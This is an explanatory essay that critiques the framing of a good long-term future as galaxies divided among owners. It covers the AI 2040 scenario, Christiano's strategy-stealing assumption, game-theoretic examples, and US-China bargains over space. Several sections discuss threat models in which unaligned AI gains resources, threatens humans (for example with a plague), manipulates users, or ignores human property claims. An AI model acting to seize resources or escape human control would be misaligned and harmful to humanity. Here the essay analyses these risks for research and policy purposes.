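# Critiques of Treating the Long-Term Future as Property Divided Among Owners

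## The idea of success as keeping a share, and what it takes for granted

The property framing describes a good long-term future as one in which each owner keeps a share of the world's resources and decides alone how to use it. In its simplest version, every person owns a portion of the reachable universe, the galaxies that spacecraft from Earth could eventually get to, and an AI system manages that portion as the owner wishes. The reachable universe holds roughly 20 billion times the ordinary matter of the Milky Way, so an equal division among eight billion people would give each person about two and a half Milky Ways' worth. One owner could keep a wilderness while another filled a galaxy with cities, and neither would need the other's permission.

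The idea comes from debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. Much of the research in those debates is about alignment, or how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Even if researchers solve that problem, somebody still has to decide what the systems are for. Dividing the resources is a simple answer, since each system then works for its owner.

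Several recent works contain some version of this picture, though not all endorse it. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy, then shows what such owners would fail to do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, offered mainly as a recommendation, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its epilogue and a supplement deal with who gets which galaxies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, the team kept this material out of the main text because they feared that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange. Some investors already talk this way about their own savings. Landymore (2026), in *Least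 Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reported such a remark by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the founder of Situational Awareness, and plainly thought it absurd.

### Why a division appeals

Dividing resources among owners lets people keep disagreeing about what a good future contains. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, separate the question of which outcomes are best from the question of which institutions are best. They see no clear answer to the first question. One person hopes for endless pleasure, and another for austere virtue. Private ownership concerns the second question, because two owners can accept the same boundary between their galaxies without agreeing on what happens inside them.

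Different values may also be satisfied by different things. The essay *Stratified Utopia* contrasts everyday values, such as raising children or enjoying the weekend, with exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. The two conflict if they compete for the same resources, but everyday life needs only resources close to Earth, and someone who wants to maximise wellbeing can do it in galaxies that no friend or relative will ever see. Both kinds of value could then be mostly satisfied, even where one person holds both.

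Division can also limit conflict. Two evenly matched parties who split a galaxy each get half of it undamaged, whereas if they fight, each has an even chance of winning whatever is left. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that groups with opposed values may expect to do better by compromising than in a winner-takes-all contest. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* presents partial moral agreement, combined with trade or compromise, as a route to a very good future. But the Center on Long-Term Risk also recommends democracy, tolerance and global governance as means of compromise, none of which requires anyone to own a galaxy, so the case for compromise supports the property framing only in part.

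The last attraction is that an owner can opt out. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, brought this up in an interview about the race to build AI. He described competitive pressure as, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, because a developer cannot go slowly when the others will not. If property were really secure, he said, individuals could ignore the risk from AI, keep some land and some resources in space, and take their time.

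Christiano was describing a condition that does not hold. He said that most resources are unclaimed, so faster technological progress brings a larger share of them, and a country ten years ahead of its rival would expand into space first. He also thought secure property would not remove the whole problem. Perhaps a third of it would remain, because people want to be richer next year whether or not anyone is racing them. His later strategy-stealing assumption also makes people's prospects depend on the share they start with. This is the claim that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain long-run influence, humans with aligned AI and similar resources could do too.

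### What ownership requires

Lawyers commonly describe ownership as a bundle of rights. The owner of a house has the right to live in it, to keep other people out, and to sell it or leave it to her children. These rights can easily be separated. A tenant can use a house but not sell it, and the owner of a protected historic building can sell it but not knock it down. Guive notes in *The case for AI property rights* that the bundle has varied a good deal, and that property in the Roman Republic was not the same as property in Song China or modern America. So the phrase "each person owns a galaxy" does not specify what the person may do with it.

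The right to transfer shares has the largest effect on how an initial division turns out. In *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critic objects that the AI Futures Project's epilogue would hand out claims to space broadly and then let people sell them, so that whoever was rich before AGI could buy up other people's galaxies and keep them for good. The critic argues that the right to sell is a design choice. A law could instead make shares inalienable, giving everyone the use of a share but forbidding them to sell it, pledge it for a loan or lease it for a thousand years. Similar rules already exist. Many legal systems ban the sale of organs, Americans cannot sign over their Social Security benefits to somebody else, and nobody may sell himself into slavery. As an example of shares that could be sold, the critic cites Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in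 state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few people within a decade. The critic admits that making shares inalienable blocks some trades that both sides want.

Each right in the bundle also needs an enforcer. A householder can keep strangers out because police and courts will back her, but *on owning galaxies* doubts that anything would back the owner of a galaxy. It argues that property always rests on somebody's power. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they were stronger, and a superintelligence would be far stronger than any state that now protects property, with no reason to respect entries in a government database. *dos capital* collects similar reactions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the race to superintelligence, compares a human property claim against such a system to a crayon note waved at the sea. Jan Kulveit mocks people who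 first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable and then, having given that up, that their shares in AI companies will be.

In the comments under *on owning galaxies*, a defender of the scenario agreed that nobody gets anything if AI turns out misaligned. But if companies succeed in building systems that follow a written specification, and the specification requires them to obey national law, the defender argued, the economy after AGI would grow out of the economy before it. The people in charge of AI companies and governments are mostly rich and have every reason to prop up the existing order, and there would be little time to replace it. The defender called this one possible scenario among many. The claim is modest and fair, but it implies that ownership protects people only for as long as the most powerful actors choose to respect it, so ownership cannot be what makes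 those actors safe.

Distance makes enforcement harder still. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of an aggressor who conquers an already settled galaxy. The settlers of nearby galaxies might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each group would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

Finally, ownership needs a rule for first acquisition, the step by which a thing that belongs to nobody becomes somebody's. A galaxy, unlike most houses, has no previous owner, so Aschenbrenner's savings plan presupposes a seller who does not yet exist. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, argues that how countries, companies or individuals first receive these resources could shape the future for a very long time. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy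 as falls on the Earth, so a country or company that seized the resources of the solar system could outgrow every rival without attacking any of them. MacAskill has warned that the rule may turn out to be "seizers keepers", and would rather delay large-scale settlement. Goldstein and Salib worry less about who starts with what, because they expect trade to move resources towards the people who can make the best use of them. Trade requires the right to transfer, which the critic of *AI 2040* would take away.

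### Four terms from economics

Even with secure rights and a fair start, separate owners can end up with results that none of them wanted. This happens in ways that economists have standard names for, and the dispute over the property framing depends on them.

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks past, including the resident who refused to contribute. Each resident would rather pay a fair share of the cost than have a dark street, but would like it even better to let the neighbours pay, which economists call free riding. Forethought applies the idea to moral public goods, which people value because they think it right that such things exist, whether or not they use them. The relief of poverty in a distant country is one example. These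 goods would matter more in space than on Earth, because an owner who never visits her galaxy can get little from it except the satisfaction of using it for a purpose she believes in.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a man buys cheap wet firewood, for example, the smoke makes the family next door cough, but the price he and the merchant agreed on doesn't include that harm.

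Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. If smoke bothers only one family, that family could offer to help pay for dry wood. If it drifts over two hundred households, somebody has to identify them, settle what each should give and pursue those who do not pay, which may cost more than the wood. Goldstein and Salib regard externalities as failures of bargaining, because when transaction costs are low, the people who suffer from an activity can pay to change it. This argument is usually traced to the economist Ronald Coase, and it makes the size of transaction costs in a world full of AI negotiators an important unknown.

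Moral trade is an exchange in which people with different values each give something up so that all do better by their own values. Suppose one of two flatmates cares most about animals and the other about global poverty. The first starts giving money to a poverty charity, and in return the second stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and believes the world is better for it. Forethought gives a similar example with two owners of galaxies. One wants her inhabitants to be blissful but allows them somewhat more freedom, and in return the other, who is devoted to freedom, finds ways to make his inhabitants happier.

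Defenders of a divided future rely on moral trade because it lets owners serve each other's ideals without a common authority. It works well enough between two flatmates. A bargain among a million people to fund a moral public good they all want is also a moral trade, but each of them does best by staying out while the others pay.

### The objections, and what the critics want instead

Critics of the property framing raise four main objections. Nobody will pay for goods that everybody shares if each owner spends only on private projects. People should have an equal say over common affairs, regardless of wealth. Some goods, such as a language or citizenship, exist only in a shared practice or relationship, so nobody can own a portion of one. And some choices have a single outcome for everybody, so owners cannot make them separately, each for their own galaxy.

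The critics object to different things. Some reject outright the idea of dividing the future as property, for reasons that have little to do with fairness. *on owning galaxies* argues chiefly that human property will not survive superintelligence, however it is divided. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* assumes that property will be secure and argues about its terms. That critic would consider the *AI 2040* future a lucky result even with its permanent inequality.

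Others would keep private ownership but add a government. Forethought wants power spread widely, and warns against "libertarian futures" in which individuals have total control of their resources, because historically, large-scale public goods have been funded by states that make people contribute. Goldstein and Salib are friendlier to markets than almost anyone else in the debate. They defend private claims to space, even on a first-come basis, but they still want democratic governments to tax, supply public goods and break up firms that grow too powerful.

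## The strategy-stealing assumption: a test of competitiveness or a goal

The strategy-stealing assumption is the most exact form of the idea that people succeed by keeping their share. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He hopes that at least 99% of the universe's resources will then end up serving purposes that humans like. The AI competes with everyone else, without being confined or switched off, and the question is whether it can turn its 1% into much more.

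### The argument from symmetry

Christiano took the core of his argument from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017), Taylor considered games in which every player picks an action and then receives a share of a prize. Each share depends on all the players' actions and on some fact about the world that the players may not know. A game is unit-sum if the shares are never negative and always add up to one. A game is symmetric if who takes which action doesn't matter, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

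Suppose there are 100 players, one unaligned AI and 99 humans. The AI's policy may involve chance, such as taking one action 70% of the time and another 30%. If each human independently adopts the same policy, all 100 players are in the same position and expect the same share. The shares add up to 100%, so each player expects 1% and the humans together expect 99%. The humans do not need to know the hidden fact about the world. If the AI's side consists of several players who coordinate, the humans form groups of the same size and coordinate within each group, but the groups need not cooperate with one another.

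The guarantee is close to proportional only for large majorities. As a commenter under Taylor's post pointed out, in some games a coalition of almost two thirds of the players cannot get more than half the prize. In other games a majority can take nearly everything. For example, if the prize goes only to players who choose the most popular of a thousand actions, a majority can secretly agree on a random action, which everyone else would have to guess.

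The unit-sum condition fixes the size of the prize, so no player can enlarge it or threaten to destroy it. It also requires players to care only about their own shares. If a player also valued a rival's share, the payoffs would no longer add up to one. Whatever one player gains another loses, so the players cannot gain as a group by acting together. This means the game cannot include a public good.

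Christiano's argument needs one more step because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that only wants to make paperclips, the field's standard example of a pointless aim, can use everything it learns to plan for making them. Humans need flexible influence, meaning resources and power they can use once they have decided what they want. The assumption is that each of the AI's plans has a counterpart that gives humans with similar resources this kind of influence. Making money is the clearest case, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and earn the profits for humans.

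Mathematicians use "strategy stealing" for a type of proof in which a player could have used whatever winning strategy the opponent is supposed to have. Christiano likewise explained to a commenter that an aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, rather than watch the rival and copy its moves.

He also argued that the real contest can be treated as roughly unit-sum because what people do today hardly changes how much there is to share. Their actions can speed up the settlement of space only by decades, while the relevant astronomical changes take billions of years. Unless they cause extinction, he argued, today's choices mostly affect how much weight different preferences carry. He admitted that he had no clean argument for the assumption but thought it was a plausible default.

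### Keeping a share and getting a good outcome

In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, noticed that people were using "strategy-stealing assumption" in two senses. In the narrow sense, humans can capture as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI with similar resources. In the broad sense, capturing that influence also leads to an acceptable outcome. Dai admitted to having switched between the two and suggested separate terms. Christiano had just given a sample sentence saying that, under the assumption, a certain AI would result in an OK outcome, and Dai guessed that this sentence required the broad sense.

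By analogy, a trustee who protects a family's estate from fraud for thirty years keeps its wealth intact, but the heirs may still spend it badly or quarrel while the shared house falls down.

Dai also questioned the word "assumption", since researchers seemed to treat the claim as a goal to achieve. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for use in arguments and would welcome another name for the research goal of making it true.

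That goal amounts to a test of AI systems. Under what Christiano calls lowered goalposts for alignment, researchers only have to make AI that is compatible with strategy-stealing. They can leave the question of what humans ultimately value for later, provided their methods do not put users at a disadvantage in the meantime. Even a modest disadvantage can greatly reduce the humans' share of resources over time. For example, the humans' AI systems might keep stopping to ask permission, which slows the growth of the humans' resources to 3% a year while the unaligned AI's resources grow by 6%. The humans' share would then fall from 99% to about 85% after a century and to about 24% after two.

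Dai doubted that a system under close human control could pass the test. Someone playing chess against a superhuman opponent may know that the opponent is building a better position and still be unable to respond except by handing every move to an AI that plays to win. Christiano answered that a user can ask for influence directly, by telling the AI to make her money and keep her in control of the company, and leave the method to the AI. It is unclear how much control she would have by then, and the two did not settle the question.

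A system could pass this test without anyone having decided how the 99 groups of humans should live together. Taylor divides the majority into groups only to show that each can do as well as the AI. Her proof would also hold if all 99 groups were dictatorships, and humans would still have kept their share if one man owned everything outside the AI's 1%.

### The failures Christiano listed

Christiano thought the assumption was a good enough approximation to act on, though not strictly true, and he described eleven ways it could fail.

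| Failure | Why humans might lose ground | Christiano's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Developers may be able to build powerful AI only with aims that nobody wants | The most important failure |
| Value drift | Later generations want different things | The main failure in history, but a small worry now |
| Institutions | Some aims may be easier than others to build an effective organisation around | A real problem, though less worrying than AI alignment |
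| Human fragility | People have to stay alive to decide what they want, and an AI can threaten them with a plague | Keeping people in storage could work as a last resort, which he doubts anyone will need |
| Manipulation | An enemy can misdirect an aligned AI by changing what its user wants | A huge liability if people are very easy to manipulate |
| Unequal persuasion | A simple ideology may win converts more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
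| Bargaining | A small group can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half | Unsure, possibly a big deal |
| Recklessness | Agents who do not mind the world ending can take risks that others refuse | Probably not a big deal |
| Coordination | Agents with simple, explicit aims can join forces more easily | Probably not a big problem |
| Simulations | Civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, where the best strategies could be strange | A small part of the picture |
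| Other preferences | People spend on things besides long-run influence | Probably small, though he was not confident |

The last failure led Christiano to narrow the claim. If the AI spends all its resources on influencing the future and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of influence could rise from 1% to about 10%. Christiano therefore counts only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. Someone who cares mostly about the present then has a smaller stake from the start, and the AI gets a one-time gain that need not keep growing. He added that the majority might take back even this gain, for example by taxing savers. Dai found this remedy too glib. People might wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long term, and then the share they gave up would be a real loss. Christiano replied that he did worry about people neglecting the long-term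 future, and especially about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

In *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on the post, the researcher Lukas Finnveden traced several of these failures to the unit-sum condition. Threats to destroy value violate it, as do public goods such as preventing extinction, because small groups have the most reason to free ride. Suppose the humans spend a tenth of their resources on preventing extinction each decade, the AI spends nothing, and growth is otherwise equal. After a century, the AI's share rises from 1% to almost 3%. The humans can copy the AI's strategy only by also spending nothing on prevention.

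### A game with a button

Dai later illustrated the difficulty with a small game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and both losing at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

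If B gets to move, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, because B then presses and wins 60% of the time. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders at once, and B wins for certain without either of them pressing the button.

A has the same button as B and could use it in the same way, but it gives up because it cares what happens if it does not win. If A put no value on B's victory, it would press the button and have a 60% chance of winning. At these odds, A surrenders whenever it values B's victory at more than 60% of its own.

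Letting B go first does not help A either. B would know that A would rather pass if given the button, since passing is worth 2.5 to A. Pressing would be worth 1.8 to B and passing 1.5, so B would press, and 40% of the time both would lose.

A rule that removed the button would restore the even chance, which A would much prefer to surrendering. But B gets 3 in the original game and would get 1.5 under the rule, so B has no reason to consent if the players have nothing else to trade. Somebody would therefore need the power to impose the rule on both players.

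The game shows that equal resources and equal options do not always protect an equal share. How much that matters depends on whether anyone really has such a button. Christiano argued that the total hardly varies, but he made an exception for extinction, which is roughly what the button risks. In a similar example he gave, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% may threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, and the 99% cannot copy the threat. He had no firm view of how serious this was.

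### Whether good values can compete

In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supposed that researchers had solved alignment and that AI systems did nearly all the work, earning resources that their owners spent on whatever they cared about. He called this picture strange, but asked whether good values could lose even if it worked.

Carlsmith distinguished two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In the first, competition can leave every party worse off than it needs to be, as in an arms race or a wasteful race to settle space. Everyone then has a reason to agree to stop, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them do so. In the second, competition favours bad values even without such waste. This problem is harder because agreement may be impossible.

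His main example is an agent with what he calls "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Someone who wants to maximise happiness can compete with a paperclip maker on equal terms, since the two do the same things until the end, when one creates happy minds and the other makes paperclips. A locust, however, might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker would gladly sign an agreement against that because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, but the locust would refuse because it wants to burn the galaxy.

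More ordinary differences could matter too. An agent with good values may refuse to lie, or may need to protect frail humans. It may also stop to consider whether the most effective strategy causes suffering, while its rival does not.

The usual remedy is to restrict the competition. Governments could ban the creation of locust-like agents or limit space settlement, reproduction or the building of weapons. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. The restrictions might be tyrannical or incompetent, and they could end growth and experiment. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of restriction, at least against locusts. An owner who kept order only in her own galaxy would not be safe from locusts bred in another.

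An audience member objected that failures of the assumption might hurt bad values as easily as good ones. Carlsmith conceded that his method was "a little cheat-sy", because he could search all possible values for one that beats his own. It would be surprising if no such values existed, but actual rivals may not hold them. This is a reasonable ground for hoping that locusts won't appear, but a weaker one for hoping that ruthless rivals won't, because ordinary ruthlessness doesn't require unusual values. Carlsmith still worried that good agents might have to become very ruthless to keep up.

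One commenter on the transcript thought there was about an 80% chance that war in space favours the defender, because attackers have to cross great distances using a lot of resources. On that view, a policy of ignoring locusts would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value. The commenter was more worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a different state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. They put the chance that someone could trigger it deliberately at around 40%. If that is right, even an agent with few resources could have something like Dai's button, and strong defences around each galaxy would not help. Both figures are one person's guesses, and much of the dispute depends on physics that nobody has worked out.

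### What the assumption can fairly be blamed for

Christiano wrote that powerful agents deciding what to do with the universe would probably not each control a share and choose independently, since they would trade, might fight, and might care what others did with their shares. To help humans act together, he suggested lotteries, fair division of what a coalition produces, and votes that could overrule certain uses of resources. He also noted that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm without having to copy its strategy. Critics who read the strategy-stealing assumption as a plan for dividing the universe are criticizing something he did not propose.

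Critics have a better case against the way Christiano measures success, which is by share of resources. Keeping 99% of resources would mean keeping nearly everything of value if people with separate holdings produced as much good as the same people acting together, but the unit-sum model cannot test this because it leaves out public goods. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Christiano's post in a comment, agreed that humans with aligned AI and 99% of resources would probably keep at least 99%, as long as they were not fighting among themselves. That condition assumes much of what governments, courts and treaties exist to achieve.

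Even peaceful and efficient owners might do little good with what they keep. When a questioner suggested to Carlsmith that competition rewards goodness because firms compete to give people what they want, he replied that markets meet demand in proportion to the resources behind it. An owner who wants as many staples as possible and another who wants as many paperclips as possible could trade profitably and keep building factories without making anyone better off.

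## Proposals to divide space among people or between great powers

Christiano asked whether people could keep their share of the universe, but left open how they would divide it among themselves. Two proposals from 2026 address that question. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* ends with a division of space among individuals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses a division between the United States and China, which they would agree on before either knows which country will come out ahead.

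### A claim for every person

In *AI 2040*, the division of space comes after a long period of caution, during which nearly everyone becomes rich. Citizens receive a yearly dividend that, according to Astral Codex Ten, rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Once superintelligent systems exist, they and human governments work out how to settle the stars.

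The plan then distributes claims to resources in space broadly across the population, and also uses auctions to determine who gets how many galaxies. As Forethought points out, a fair auction lets someone with twice as much money buy twice as many stars, so the result reproduces the existing distribution of wealth. Equal claims give everyone the same share at first, but in the scenario the shares become unequal because people may trade their claims for assets on Earth.

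A nurse who has no plans for her galaxy might happily trade it for a house by the sea, and a man who owns several such houses and wants more galaxies would be just as pleased with the trade. Millions of such trades would leave most of space with people who were already rich, and the team accepts this result. Some families would permanently remain far poorer than others, though rich by the standards of 2026.

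The team also considered several safeguards. One is a waiting period before anyone may sell, which the team calls somewhat paternalistic. Another is to release the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on, so that an early mistake affects only part of the total. If the gaps kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would be released after ten billion years. By then the expansion of the universe would have carried many galaxies out of reach, so a workable schedule would have to be faster. The epilogue sets aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically, a reward that a critic of the scenario expects people to game.

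Finally, some rules would apply everywhere, regardless of owner. Nobody could keep slaves or torture anyone, and an AI guard on each probe might stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. The team admits that defining slavery and torture precisely may take an advanced superintelligence, because it requires deciding which experiences are bad. This matters a great deal if an owner can create new kinds of minds.

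One reader asked why people shouldn't first have the AI systems solve the other big philosophical problems too, if the systems are good enough to solve that one. One of the scenario's writers largely agreed, explaining that the team included the galaxy claims mainly to give a concrete picture of what a solution might look like. The writer said that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to trustworthy AI systems by then, but conceded that building systems this good at philosophy may be very hard.

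### What happens when people can sell

Forethought and the critic both compare tradable claims to Russia's privatization vouchers. In October 1992 the Russian government began giving out nearly 150 million vouchers, one to each citizen. Each had a face value of 10,000 roubles and could be exchanged for shares in state companies. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, promised that one voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars. Vouchers mostly traded for between $4 and $20 before the programme ended in mid-1994. At $10 each, all the vouchers together would have cost about $1.5 billion.

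Forethought blames hyperinflation and people's unfamiliarity with shares for the hasty sales that left a few insiders with the wealth. But many Russians put their vouchers into investment funds or the firms where they worked, and special terms for employees helped managers keep control. Some of the largest fortunes came later, from 1995, when the government pledged stakes in big companies to banks in return for loans and then forfeited the stakes. A 45% stake in the oil company Yukos sold for $159 million. Ordinary citizens had never held those shares, so their freedom to sell explains only part of the concentration of wealth.

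The people in *AI 2040* would also be in a much stronger position than Russians were in 1992, because with a dividend of $1.6 million a year they would not have to sell a galaxy to buy food. Another commenter doubted that many people could sell even if they wanted to, because everyone's claims together would be worth far more than all the money on Earth.

That second point is weaker than it looks. Russian industry was also worth far more than the cash that buyers had, and it sold at low prices. A claim's price depends on what its holder will accept, and someone who expects to live and die on Earth may accept very little for a galaxy. A waiting period gives her time to learn what she owns, but if she still doesn't want it, she will sell as soon as the rules allow.

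To stop shares from becoming concentrated through sales, the critic would make them inalienable. The critic doubts that the resources would then lie idle, since an owner with no other ideas could have them mined and the output sent home.

The drawback of barring people from promising away future claims is clearest in insurance, which Forethought illustrates with two people, Annie and Bob. Each will have 100 units of resources if space turns out to be valuable and 10 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie cares only about her average outcome. Bob is more cautious and would accept a guaranteed 32 units in place of his gamble. He agrees to give Annie 30 units in the good case if she gives him 8 in the bad one. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's new position is worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35 units. They could not make this deal if neither were allowed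 to promise away part of a future claim.

Forethought suggests a cap as a compromise between free sale and a complete ban. If nobody could stake more than 10% of an eventual claim, a person who made a foolish bargain would lose at most that share, and Annie and Bob could still make a smaller deal. Forethought also suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing, and letting a court or an agreed AI system cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. It would be hard to separate bad decisions from bad luck, because the loser of any bet wishes he had not made it.

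Inalienability also does not remove the demand for influence. Forethought expects that people would trade political support if a public agency ran the resources on everyone's behalf. Most democracies forbid selling votes, but Americans are generally allowed to agree to swap them, as legislators routinely do.

The critic also suggested leaving most of space unassigned. People would allocate the first 1,000 light-years now and each further 1,000-light-year shell later, through some future competition or civic process. The reachable universe extends more than ten billion light-years, so the first allocation would cover almost none of it. If the first round went badly, people could change the rules before the next.

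A commenter objected that someone could win later rounds by copying himself or by quickly raising many descendants who share his aims. The commenter suggested counting all copies of a person as one participant, and argued that forcing one's aims on one's children could violate the scenario's universal rights. These may be good rules, but someone would have to keep a register of participants, decide who counts as a copy and judge the contest, so the proposal amounts to creating a government that occasionally distributes territory.

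### A bargain before the race is decided

Forethought's model of a deal between two countries is mainly about when they make it. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today, and each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody else could resist it. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. The countries could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

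The gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average, so a country that cared only about its average would very slightly prefer racing to an even split of 5,000. Forethought instead assumes that governments value *r* units at log₁₀(*r*), so that going from 10 units to 100 is as great an improvement as going from 100 to 1,000. Winning 10,000 units is then worth 4 and ending up with 1 unit is worth 0, so a 50% chance of each is worth 2. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2. Each country should therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the race, and the even split offers fifty times as much.

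The two countries together need only 200 units to be as well off as if they had raced. That leaves 9,800 to bargain over, and any split that gives each side more than 1% of the total would leave both better off than racing.

As one side pulls ahead, the gamble becomes worth more to it and less to the other. If the stronger country has a probability *p* of winning, the gamble is worth as much to it as receiving 10^(4*p*) units for certain, and as much to the weaker country as receiving 10^(4(1−*p*)) units for certain.

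| Stronger side's chance of winning | Guarantee that matches the gamble for the stronger side | Guarantee that matches it for the weaker side | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The stronger side would accept an even split until its chance of winning reaches about 92%. At 99%, a deal is still possible, but the stronger side would insist on about 91% of everything, and the weaker side would settle for almost nothing.

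Forethought concludes that the two countries should make a deal as early as they can, even if one already leads. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning, which leaves 8,409 units to bargain over. News next year will move its chance to 90% or 70%, with equal probability, leaving 6,016 or 9,353 units respectively. The average, 7,685, is lower than the current amount because news that favours the stronger side takes away more than news that favours the weaker side adds.

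The leader may still be tempted to wait. If the two sides always divided the gains from a deal evenly, the leader would get 5,789 units by signing today, while waiting for the news would be worth as much to it as a certain 6,091. The weaker side would get 4,211 by signing today, and waiting would be worth 3,759 to it. Together they value waiting at 9,850 units, less than the 10,000 available today, so the weaker side can offer the leader enough extra to make signing now better for both, a bargain of the kind Coase had in mind.

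The size of the gain depends heavily on the use of a logarithm. In a simpler example, Forethought uses square roots, which describe a less cautious country. By that measure, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 2,550 units, so the even split is about twice as good instead of fifty times. The result also assumes that each government cares only about how much it has. If both cared only about having more than the other, every gain for one would be a loss for the other, and no split could beat the race for both. Real governments probably care about both how much they have and whether they are ahead, and strategists in Washington and Beijing often talk as though being ahead matters most.

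### Making the bargain hold

The agreement would be most fragile once one side became confident of winning. That side could then take 10,000 units instead of the 5,000 it had promised to accept, and no court could enforce the promise. Concern for its reputation and the threat of sanctions would do little to restrain a country that was about to become unchallengeable.

Forethought considers having both countries grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to cheat successfully. Each would punish small violations before they became large ones. This works if each can see what the other is doing, if no single violation can decide the contest, and if both care enough about the future. The American and Soviet arms treaties worked on a similar principle, with satellites and inspectors checking the missiles. The two countries also limited their defences against missiles, because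 each had more reason to show restraint while it remained vulnerable.

Keeping the American and Chinese economies growing in step would take close supervision. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. In *AI 2040* the two governments confine the fastest growth to special zones that both can monitor, and they inspect each other's data centres. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Forethought is less sure that monitoring would work, since a country might secretly build the technologies that matter most.

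A shorter agreement would require less trust. It might cover only the resources that people could use within twenty years, with new talks towards the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know what Antarctica was worth. But whichever country was stronger at the new talks would get better terms. Knowing this, both countries might spend the twenty years competing to become the stronger one.

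Advanced AI might let governments bind themselves to agreements. Each could install a system that automatically punished the other side's violations, or one that damaged its own country if its leaders broke the agreement. Each government would have to check that the other's system worked that way. The two could also build a joint military force strong enough to defeat either of them, controlled by AI systems that enforced the terms. People have long feared that someone would capture such a force. Forethought thinks AI systems that both sides had designed and inspected might be harder to capture than human commanders.

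Forethought is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work, though more hopeful than not. The joint force is probably the most convincing, and also the least like a simple division. Each country would control its half of the universe only because the two had created an institution more powerful than either.

Everybody else would depend on that institution too. Forethought's basic argument for early deals is that both parties gain and nobody else is hurt, but almost four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. If the alternative is that one country takes everything, a treaty between two may leave the others no worse off, though it would still take away their chance of a larger agreement. *AI 2040* offers other countries somewhat better terms. They join the arrangement before superintelligence arrives, follow its rules and receive part of the new wealth,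 but have little real voting power.

### The people who would live there

The crowns of Castile and Portugal made a bargain of this kind at Tordesillas in June 1494. They agreed on a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal could claim new lands to the east of it and Castile new lands to the west. Neither side knew what was out there, so this was an early deal under uncertainty in Forethought's sense. It served both crowns fairly well by helping them avoid a war over their discoveries.

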